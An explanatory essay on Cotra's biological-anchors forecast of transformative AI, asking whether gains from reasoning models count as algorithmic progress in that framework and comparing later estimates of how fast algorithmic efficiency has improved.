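# Are Reasoning-Model Gains Algorithmic Progress or a Paradigm Break for Compute-Based AI Forecasts?

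## How compute-anchored forecasts work

A compute-anchored forecast estimates the year in which someone could afford the computation to build a very capable AI system. The forecaster estimates how much computation the system would take and how much someone could afford in each coming year, then finds the year in which the two figures meet. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. When she posted it that September, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had worked mostly on the structure.

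Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In 2021, Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of roughly every 25.

Compute-anchored forecasts measure computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training run is the long computation that sets them by trial and error. For language models, most of that computation has gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as playing a game or answering a question, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Inference is the use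 of a trained model, and each use requires more computation.

Older forecasts left out the cost of training. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described a 1990s tradition, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, of comparing the human brain's computing power with the falling price of chips. Those writers expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this was too early because someone with a computer powerful enough to run a mind would still need the program. In her report, she mostly tries to estimate the cost of finding that program through training.

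### The structure of the calculation

The forecast has a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side is the 2020 training requirement, the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Methods improve, so the requirement falls over time:

training requirement in year Y = 2020 training requirement ÷ efficiency gained since 2020

The divisor is the algorithmic-progress term. On the supply side is the largest training run that any project could pay for:

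affordable FLOP in year Y = FLOP per dollar in year Y × dollars a project will spend on one run

Cotra gives the 2020 training requirement a very wide probability distribution because she is uncertain of its value. The output for each year is therefore the probability that the requirement has dropped below what a project can afford.

She spent most of her effort on the 2020 training requirement and got the other quantities by extending trends. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In her model, algorithmic progress halves the training requirement every two to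 three years, up to a limit that differs between her hypotheses.

### The 2020 training requirement

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the requirement has to come from somewhere other than past examples. Cotra uses biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible on a certain amount of hardware, and she asks what it would take to train a neural network of about that size. Her formula is

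training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to read three or four words. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She multiplies this by ten to account for two differences between the brain and a transformative model. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (she compares cameras with eyes), which alone would raise the figure more than tenfold, but the model would not need every human ability, which offsets part of the increase.

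P is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly stable number of operations per parameter, and she uses that ratio to get a central estimate of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The last factor, K·Pᵅ, is the number of units of feedback needed to set all the model's parameters. K and α come from measurements on existing models. With α near 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the feedback.

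The remaining variable, H, is the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time a model must act before it gets one useful unit of training feedback. Cotra gives several examples in the Filan interview. A language model guesses a word and finds out at once whether it was right. A StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game to learn whether the strategy worked, and a student may spend an hour on a maths problem before checking the answer. Evolution has the longest horizon of these examples, because an animal lives for years and the only feedback is whether it reproduced. Each guess, game, problem or lifetime counts as one data point, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to its length.

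Cotra works through the example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She takes H to be an hour, or 3,600 seconds, and assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 65 billion hours of play and a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Her printed version has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but only 3 billion fits her total.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, the run would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such a model.

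H is also her largest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, depending on how people would train the model. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection seems to have produced that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training for it might need feedback on a similar timescale. But long tasks often break up into short ones. Karnofsky gives an example in *Forecasting transformative AI*. A model that has learned to add a good next sentence to a half-finished essay can write the whole essay by repeating that step, without being trained on a million complete essays.

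A real training run would mix short and long horizons, and its effective horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose developers devote a fraction q of the training data to skills that play out over one second, the same fraction of the remaining data to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculates that the run's effective horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

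### The six anchors

Cotra uses six hypotheses, called biological anchors, each of which gives a distribution for the 2020 training requirement. Three are neural-network anchors, which use the formula above with a short, medium or long horizon H and have medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing power and a long horizon, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The lifetime anchor starts instead from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this about a thousandfold because machines have historically needed far more experience than people to learn the same thing. The evolution anchor uses the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons.

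| Anchor | Horizon, where it applies | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All anchors too low | – | – | 10% |

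Cotra weighted each hypothesis by how likely she judged it to describe the workable route that needs the least compute. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn nearly all the criticism she received. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median barely moved, but the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

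Cotra also cuts off the bottom of every distribution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra reasons that if that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore gives no probability to lower amounts and reduces the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

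The last row of the table covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra gives this a 10% probability, and in those cases the forecast has no transformative AI this century. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50%, partly because AlphaStar can do much more than the first jellyfish-like animals could, even though its whole training run amounts to less than one second of evolution by her count.

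### The dates

As a rough calculation, a run at the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A project limited to one per cent of American GDP, then about $200 billion, could afford the run only after its cost fell by a factor of 1.5 million, which is between 20 and 21 halvings. Cheaper chips halve the cost every 2.5 years and better methods halve it every two to three years, so together they would take about 25 years, making the run affordable in the mid-2040s. Cheaper chips alone would take about 50 years. Even at the modest rate that Cotra chose, algorithmic progress therefore brings the date forward by about 25 years in this example.

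The full model uses trends that flatten out and a mixture of anchors instead of one number, and its median is somewhat later, at 2052. According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability reaches 10% by 2031 and about 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid overstating its precision.

These are dates at which a project could afford to train one transformative model, and Cotra uses them as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that transformative AI could arrive sooner if a collection of specialised models had the same effect before any single model could, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments. She thought this uncertainty was considerable, though smaller than the uncertainty within her forecasting model, where the estimates of the 2020 training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude.

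### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits large-scale reinforcement learning for this ability and puts o1 in the 89th percentile on problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. This report uses "reasoning training" to mean reinforcement learning that rewards a model for written reasoning that ends in a correct answer. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think when answering, a result that Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* highlights as important. Improving a model's answers by using more computation at inference is called inference scaling.

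Defenders of the compute-anchored framework hold that reasoning-model gains are another improvement in methods, which forecasters can express as a multiple of training compute and include in the algorithmic-progress term. Critics hold that the gains come from a different way of producing capability, so the 2020 training requirement, however much forecasters discount it, no longer describes how AI is advancing.

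## Which methods the 2020 report took as given

Cotra uses "2020 methods" to mean whatever researchers in 2020 could have got working in about two to five years if they had had the computation. Her default is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, but she also allows for other techniques that "researchers could design in a few years of effort". The training runs she sketches for the anchors are illustrations. She would count an anchor as correct if researchers came up with a quite different run that needed about as much computation as the anchor predicts.

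Reasoning training is arguably a 2020 method in this sense. OpenAI released o1 about four years after the draft, and developers were already using language models and reinforcement learning in 2020. The timing is only a rough guide, because Cotra imagines researchers who get all the computation at the start, while real researchers got it gradually. But her definition does not restrict 2020 methods to pretraining.

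Little of her calculation depends on the state of the art in 2020. She told Filan that the approach was "kind of timeless", because someone could have made the basic argument about the brain's computing power at any point since about 1950. She drew on the technology of 2020 for her judgment that a transformative model should be ten times the size of the brain, for the ratio of computation to parameters, and for the data requirement. She based the data requirement mainly on measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, on language models with between 100,000 and a billion parameters. She made the distribution for model size wide enough that shifting it by ten years of algorithmic progress, in either direction, would make little difference.

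Cotra's argument depends on one strong assumption, which she described to Filan. She assumed that some amount of computation in the biological range would let researchers work out how to train a transformative model within a few years of getting it. Under her model, someone who gives this assumption only a 10% probability should give transformative AI no more than a 10% probability this century. Cotra thought breakthroughs might bring the date forward but were not necessary.

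### Arrival by a different path

Cotra also wrote about what would happen if AI took another route. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy, quotes these passages in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to a critique by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one passage, Cotra explains that she is estimating how likely it is that some project could get enough computation to train one transformative model with "contemporary ML methods", provided that prices, spending and algorithms follow business-as-usual trends. She is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI.

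Under the heading "What if TAI is developed through a different path?", she argues that her estimate is still informative in that case. By the time a project can afford the path she describes, somebody may well have developed transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route". She applies this argument even to a new AI paradigm too different to be usefully called a descendant of modern machine learning. A cheaper path would bring the date forward, but it would not invalidate her cost estimate for the original path.

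Epoch AI therefore describes the result as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date, and Karnofsky makes the same point in the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra went further. She accepted that cheaper paths should make her probabilities too low, but she weighed this against other distortions that made them too high and decided to treat the output as a "rough central estimate". According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, the report was right about how much AI would gain from scale, but a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Predicting too late a date counts against the report as a central estimate, but not as an upper bound.

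Cotra expected her model to overstate the probability of transformative AI at early dates such as 2025, because developers would lack data or still be testing for robustness and complying with regulation. She expected it to understate the probability at late dates such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. If reasoning training is such a path, developers were using it by 2024.

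### Early descriptions of similar techniques

Several passages in the draft, including one on programming, describe techniques close to those that developers later used for reasoning models. By July 2020, language models could already complete code as a programmer typed. TabNine's was based on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and Microsoft had trained another on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra thought developers could improve such models with reinforcement learning. The reward would come from a second network trained on several signals, including whether the code ran without errors, whether it passed unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works as intended) and what human reviewers thought of it. She added that the model might write some of the unit tests itself.

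A unit test is a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an output is right. Verifiers are central to reasoning training, but Cotra expected much less from them. The passage is from a discussion of useful but less than transformative work that models could learn with short horizons, such as customer service, scheduling and copy-editing. She thought such models could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient.

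The 2020 report comes closest to describing reasoning training in its list of reasons why the effective horizon length might be shorter than it looks. People often reach long-range decisions through a series of short steps. In Cotra's example, someone sells a company because the offer is good, thinks the offer is good because the company is not worth more, and thinks it is not worth more because they have no good ideas for attracting the users who would justify a higher price. A developer could train a model on steps of this size, chain them into a long deduction or a large tree search, and then train the model to imitate the final result directly. The model would then learn a long-horizon skill from short-horizon training.

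Cotra's precedents are Expert Iteration, an algorithm by Anthony and colleagues, and the method DeepMind used for its game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves, a search explores where they lead, and the network then learns to predict the moves that did best in the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The main difference from o1 is that Cotra's model learns to produce the end result without the chain of reasoning, whereas o1, even after training, writes one out each time someone uses it.

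Human feedback could also shorten the horizon. An overseer who knows which behaviour will lead to good results later can reward it immediately, much as adults praise a small child for doing homework or brushing their teeth. Cotra thought this would be particularly effective if a network could learn to evaluate behaviour with far fewer parameters than it takes to produce it. A small number of human ratings would then be enough to train that network, which could score many more attempts by the main model.

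She thought that some long-horizon skills might need little training of their own. A large model that practises arithmetic on numbers of increasing length will probably learn the general rules, and can then handle numbers much longer than any in its training data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes about 20 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could beat people even though its own strategy was mediocre.

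### What a shorter horizon does to the forecast

Cotra treats these techniques as ways to reduce H, the effective horizon length, so they lower the 2020 training requirement without changing the algorithmic-progress term. Because the requirement is proportional to H, a model that gets useful feedback every minute instead of every hour needs one sixtieth of the training FLOP, other things equal. In her example of a model that learns new video games, the cost would fall from $200 million to a little over $3 million. Algorithmic progress at her rate, which halves the requirement every two to three years, would take 12 to 18 years to produce the same reduction.

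Dividing the requirement by 60 gives the same date as multiplying the efficiency gain by 60, but the choice matters because Cotra already counted some of the benefit. She gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% partly because she thought techniques like these might work. A forecaster who keeps her full distribution and adds reasoning training as an extra efficiency gain counts part of the benefit twice. Moving weight from the medium and long horizons to the short one, whose median requirement is about 3,000 times lower than the medium horizon's, would be more consistent.

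Cotra does not keep the two terms entirely separate. She expected that developers would need to build up a lot of infrastructure and know-how before they could take full advantage of these techniques, so a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. This describes methods improving over time. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely in later years, but she did not include this in hers. She told Filan that she could have represented breakthroughs by letting the weights on the anchors change over the century, but she would have had to make up the rate of change and did not believe it was important. Defenders can therefore point out that she foresaw techniques much like reasoning training, but her published dates do not account for those techniques becoming more workable.

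It is also unclear whether reasoning training shortens the horizon. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it receives a reward. At three or four words per subjective second, a chain of 10,000 words takes 42 to 56 minutes. Taken literally, this is medium-horizon training, much like Cotra's example of the hour-long maths problem. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, would need about 1.7 trillion units of feedback under her formula, and no developer has that many hour-long problems.

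The formula can still fit if nearly all of the feedback comes from pretraining. Some of the people Cotra spoke to thought that learning to predict what comes next would account for almost all the difficulty and compute of training. On this view, the model learns concepts that carry over to other skills, so it needs very little further training to reach human level. If a million hour-long problems were enough on top of 1.7 trillion one-second predictions, they would raise the average horizon, and with it the training compute, by only about 0.2%. Cotra was at first more sympathetic to the view that long-horizon training would use most of the compute, but ended up very uncertain.

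When Filan asked Cotra what evidence would change the weights on her anchors, she described a case of this kind, a puzzle game like Baba Is You in which a good player might take an hour over a level and gets no score until it is solved. She would put a lot more weight on short horizons if a model learned to play it with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies. Filan asked whether such a result would mean that models were learning to reason logically instead of using trial and error. Cotra thought this was a reasonable hypothesis but took no position on what would be happening inside the model.

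Reasoning training on hard maths problems is close to her test, and the figures above suggest that it takes much less compute than an hour-long horizon would imply. The comparison is imperfect because she did not say how much pretraining the game-playing model could have. Still, by her standard, the success of reasoning models is a reason to lower the 2020 training requirement.

### The argument from meta-learning

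Cotra doubted that short horizons would be enough because she thought a transformative model would probably need meta-learning, in which a training procedure such as SGD produces a model that has its own, more efficient way of learning new things. To speed up economic growth tenfold on its own, a model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would keep running into subjects that its training data did not fully cover, and it would need to learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

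SGD is far less efficient than that. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, whereas professional players generally train for a few. GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Researchers had used SGD for decades without dramatically reducing the amount of experience it needs, so Cotra thought it unlikely that they could design a learning algorithm by hand that came close to human efficiency. The remaining option was to have SGD search for a model that learns well. It might take a long time to tell which of two similar models learns better, so she compared that time to the length of a generation in evolution.

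GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Cotra did not see this as a strong demonstration of meta-learning, because a person would already know how to do most of the tasks and could finish them in under a minute. She thought that existing models might be too small and their training horizons too short. One way to lengthen the horizon was to have many copies of a model compete and cooperate in a simulated world for several subjective years at a time. Another was to let a model spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, proving a theorem or writing a novel before giving it feedback. The theorem example has the same structure as reasoning training, but with a much longer chain of reasoning.

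Even a small share of such training would account for most of the compute. If one per cent of the data points each took a year, the effective horizon would be at least 3.7 days, however short the rest were. Cotra called the multi-year horizon a "naive" default and expected the techniques described above to reduce it. She thought the most likely result was a reduction by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. She thought a reduction to seconds or minutes, which would take a further factor of about 1,000, was less likely.

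Reasoning models do not settle this. A model that solves maths and programming problems after relatively little long-horizon training is good evidence that those skills can be learned with little compute. It is weaker evidence about the ability Cotra had in mind, which is learning an unfamiliar job over several months. But she did not think developers would necessarily have to train that ability. If some long-horizon skills still took too much compute to train, people might make up for the model's weaknesses, and together they might still produce enough economic value to count as transformative.

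### Thinking time after training

Cotra has no separate variable for how long the finished model may think about a question. In her derivation of the training requirement, the computation for running a model appears only as F, with a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She assumes that the model works at about human speed. F is in the formula because training consists of running the model over and over. If the model reasons for an hour per problem during training, H includes that hour.

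This is a reasonable simplification given her numbers. A model that thought continuously for a subjective year would use about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the medium-horizon training requirement. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an hour of thinking would have cost $360 in 2020, and on her price trend that would fall about a thousandfold in 25 years. She told Filan that she started from the idea of a virtual worker about as capable, fast and cheap as a human one, so she had running costs in mind.

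She leaves out the possibility of training a smaller model and letting it think for longer, though some of her remarks come close. She notes that a system could in principle do a great deal of computation with very few parameters, and mentions Deep Blue, the chess computer, as a program with only some learned parameters. She also expected researchers to increase computation per parameter if they could, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. But she was sceptical that they could soon reach the extreme ratio in the genome anchor, where each parameter takes part in millions of operations per step. Her composed reasoning steps can involve a long chain or a large search, but she presents these as a way to train a model that can later do without them.

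If longer thinking allowed a model a tenth of the size to do the same work, Cotra's formula would give a training requirement about 63 times lower. A factor of ten comes from running a smaller model during training, and a factor of 6.3 comes from needing fewer training examples. The extra thinking would use more compute for every answer, which the formula leaves out.

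## The algorithmic-progress term and its measured rate

Defenders of compute-based forecasts count reasoning gains under the algorithmic-progress term, the part of the forecast that Cotra studied least. She said so in her draft and expected many readers to want different numbers. Most later researchers have estimated faster progress than she assumed, in some cases more than ten times faster.

### How Cotra chose the rate

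Cotra distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs. Incremental progress comes from researchers steadily refining network designs and learning algorithms, while a breakthrough takes the training of a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The halving times in her model describe incremental progress.

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 network, on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Across the six networks, the computation required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra also noted that, on unchanged hardware, the running time of programs for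 a class of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. For an older survey by Katja Grace, she relied on a colleague's reading, which put halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than these sources implied. Image classification and optimisation are narrow problems with clear scores, which lets many researchers work on them directly. No transformative model existed for researchers to work on in this way, so any savings would have to come from methods developed for other purposes. She also thought one halving might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or about 1.2x to 1.4x a year, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

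Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's main source had already understated the pace of progress at the frontier, because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019 and the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets. A 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also on ImageNet, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another compute-anchored forecast, starts from their rate of about 2.5x a year and applies a separate multiplier for how much progress towards transformative models might differ from it. This addresses Cotra's worry about narrow tasks and keeps the measured rate separate from the judgment about how well it generalises. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single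 fixed value where a distribution would have been better.

### The limits on total improvement

Cotra also limited how much each anchor's requirement could ever fall through better methods. The last two columns below show how long it would take to reach that limit if methods improved at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Halving time | Largest total improvement | Time to limit at Cotra's rate | Time to limit at 3x a year |
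|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100x | 23 years | 4.2 years |
| Short-horizon network | 3 years | 100x | 20 years | 4.2 years |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000x | 30 years | 6.3 years |
| Medium-horizon network | 2 years | 1,000x | 20 years | 6.3 years |
| Long-horizon network | 2 years | 10,000x | 27 years | 8.4 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000x | 33 years | 10.5 years |

At Cotra's own rates, her limits on algorithmic progress hardly matter before 2040. At 3x a year, a common later estimate, the short-horizon anchor reaches its limit in early 2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1. A forecaster who accepts both the faster rate and Cotra's limit therefore can't fit reasoning gains into that anchor's algorithmic-progress term. Cotra could reply that the 3x rate applies to existing language models and that the compute required for a transformative model falls more slowly.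 But that reply would also weaken the case for using the faster rate in her model.

The limits on algorithmic progress can matter more than its rate. The earlier example, a medium-horizon run with a $200 billion budget, needed costs to fall by a factor of 1.5 million. If better methods can contribute at most 1,000x, cheaper chips have to supply the remaining 1,500x, which takes about 26 years on Cotra's price trend. The run then becomes affordable in about 2046, whether methods reach their limit in 20 years or in six. Without the limit, progress of 3x a year makes it affordable in about 2030. Rescuing the forecast by updating this term therefore requires raising the limit as well as the rate, but most of the research since 2020 has been about the rate.

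### Later estimates for language models

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's size, training data and release date to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x, after an update to the data.

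Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a general capability score in place of text-prediction loss. A single benchmark is no use over a long period, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. They therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, and assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. They also let benchmarks differ in how quickly scores rise as that gap changes. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

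C = k·ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models of one generation share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k across the three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to get the same rise in capability. The central estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore 6x a year.

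The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues had to estimate from only 12 models. The LLaMA 2 models give 4x a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three generations run from 1x to 50x. They also tried other methods on the same data. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7x, and a simple regression on compute and release date gave 20x. Tracking the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given level of capability gave a median of 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x, and they considered it quite unreliable.

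In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. To remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about 3x a year. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli gives their figure as 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x, and cautions that it comes from a small set of models over a short period. Over the same years, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by 3x to 18x a year as models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

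*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving time beside the 3x a year from inference prices and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but they do not measure the same thing. Cotra's term applies to training compute, and developers can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. For example, they might train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Inference prices would then fall, while the cost of training a model to that level of performance would rise.

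The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured capability by an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, he found the first model to reach it and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. The median across capability levels was 16x a year, and an average using his own weights was 57x. His overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

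An Epoch AI newsletter of personal views gives a guess of about 10x a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Tadepalli, who needs a rate for a model of AI systems speeding up AI research, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He gave half the weight to the price data because he was mainly interested in inference. His result is much lower partly because his pool excludes both estimates based on broad capability scores.

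### Why the estimates differ

Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old method would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

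Catch-up can be faster because the first model helps developers build its successors. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count the compute for the smaller model but not the larger one, so they record a large efficiency gain. Developers can also use a strong model to write training data for a weaker one, and the first success shows competitors that the result is possible.

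Cotra's term applies to a model that nobody has yet trained, so it is closer to frontier progress. Nobody can distil the first transformative model from an earlier one. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities but does not let a developer reach higher ones with the same compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for a similar reason. Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers will keep using existing models to build new ones, and adds that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. Including distilled models lowered the 2025 paper's estimate only slightly, from 6x to about 5x.

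Benchmarks and text-prediction loss also measure different improvements. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect some of the benefit of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reasoning training. Scores can also rise because developers tune a model to well-known tests or because test questions leak into its training data. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting and did not count inference compute, so part of the training compute saving he measured is offset by compute used later at inference.

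One of his own comparisons, between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows this. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reasons before it answers, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. By his estimates, it did better on the benchmarks with 11 times less training compute, which fits his 60x-a-year trend. It also wrote about seven times as much text during the tests and cost more to run. Cotra's framework would count the whole factor of 11 as algorithmic progress, because her formula has no term for the extra thinking.

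The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* narrowed the disagreement. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark paper, suspected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong. He still thought the method overstated catch-up, partly because later models are more likely to use reasoning training, but he agreed that 3x was too low. Scher expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about 20x over the next year, and Shah expected about 13x.

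Part of the measured progress may not come from better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that at 10x a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks' designs do not look different enough to account for that. It credits Beren Millidge with the best case that much of the gain came from better data, including filtered web text and examples written by other models. Some of the gain also came from the growth in compute itself, because a few changes, including the switch to the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. Cotra described incremental progress as improvement in architectures and learning algorithms, so these estimates cover more than she had in mind. This hardly matters for the forecast date, since better data also lowers training costs. It matters more for extrapolation, because a one-time improvement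 in data quality does not guarantee further savings at the same rate.

### Selection bias

Most of these estimates come from comparing models that developers chose to build, and developers with more compute may also have better or worse methods. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated algorithmic progress, argued in 2025 that this can badly distort the result. In an invented example, tenfold compute adds 10 points to a capability score, and a large developer uses ten times as much compute as a small one. The large developer also has better methods, which add another 5 points. An analyst who assumes that everyone's methods are equally good in a given year would attribute the whole 15-point gap to compute.

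The next year, both developers use ten times more compute and both scores rise by 20 points. Compute contributed 10 of those points and better methods the other 10, so the better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. The analyst, however, attributes 15 points to compute and only 5 to methods, and calculates a gain of 10^(5/15), or about 2.2x. If the small developer had instead had the better methods, by the same 5 points, the analyst would see a gap of only 5 points, attribute 15 of the 20 points to methods, and calculate a gain of 10^(15/5), or 1,000x, although the true gain would still be 10x.

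The 2024 estimate is vulnerable to this problem because its model assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the date. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, calls the critique potentially devastating and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, 3x a year would become about 1.13x, which is slower than Cotra assumed. The true rate could equally be faster than estimated, and nobody has good data on which labs had the better methods in which years.

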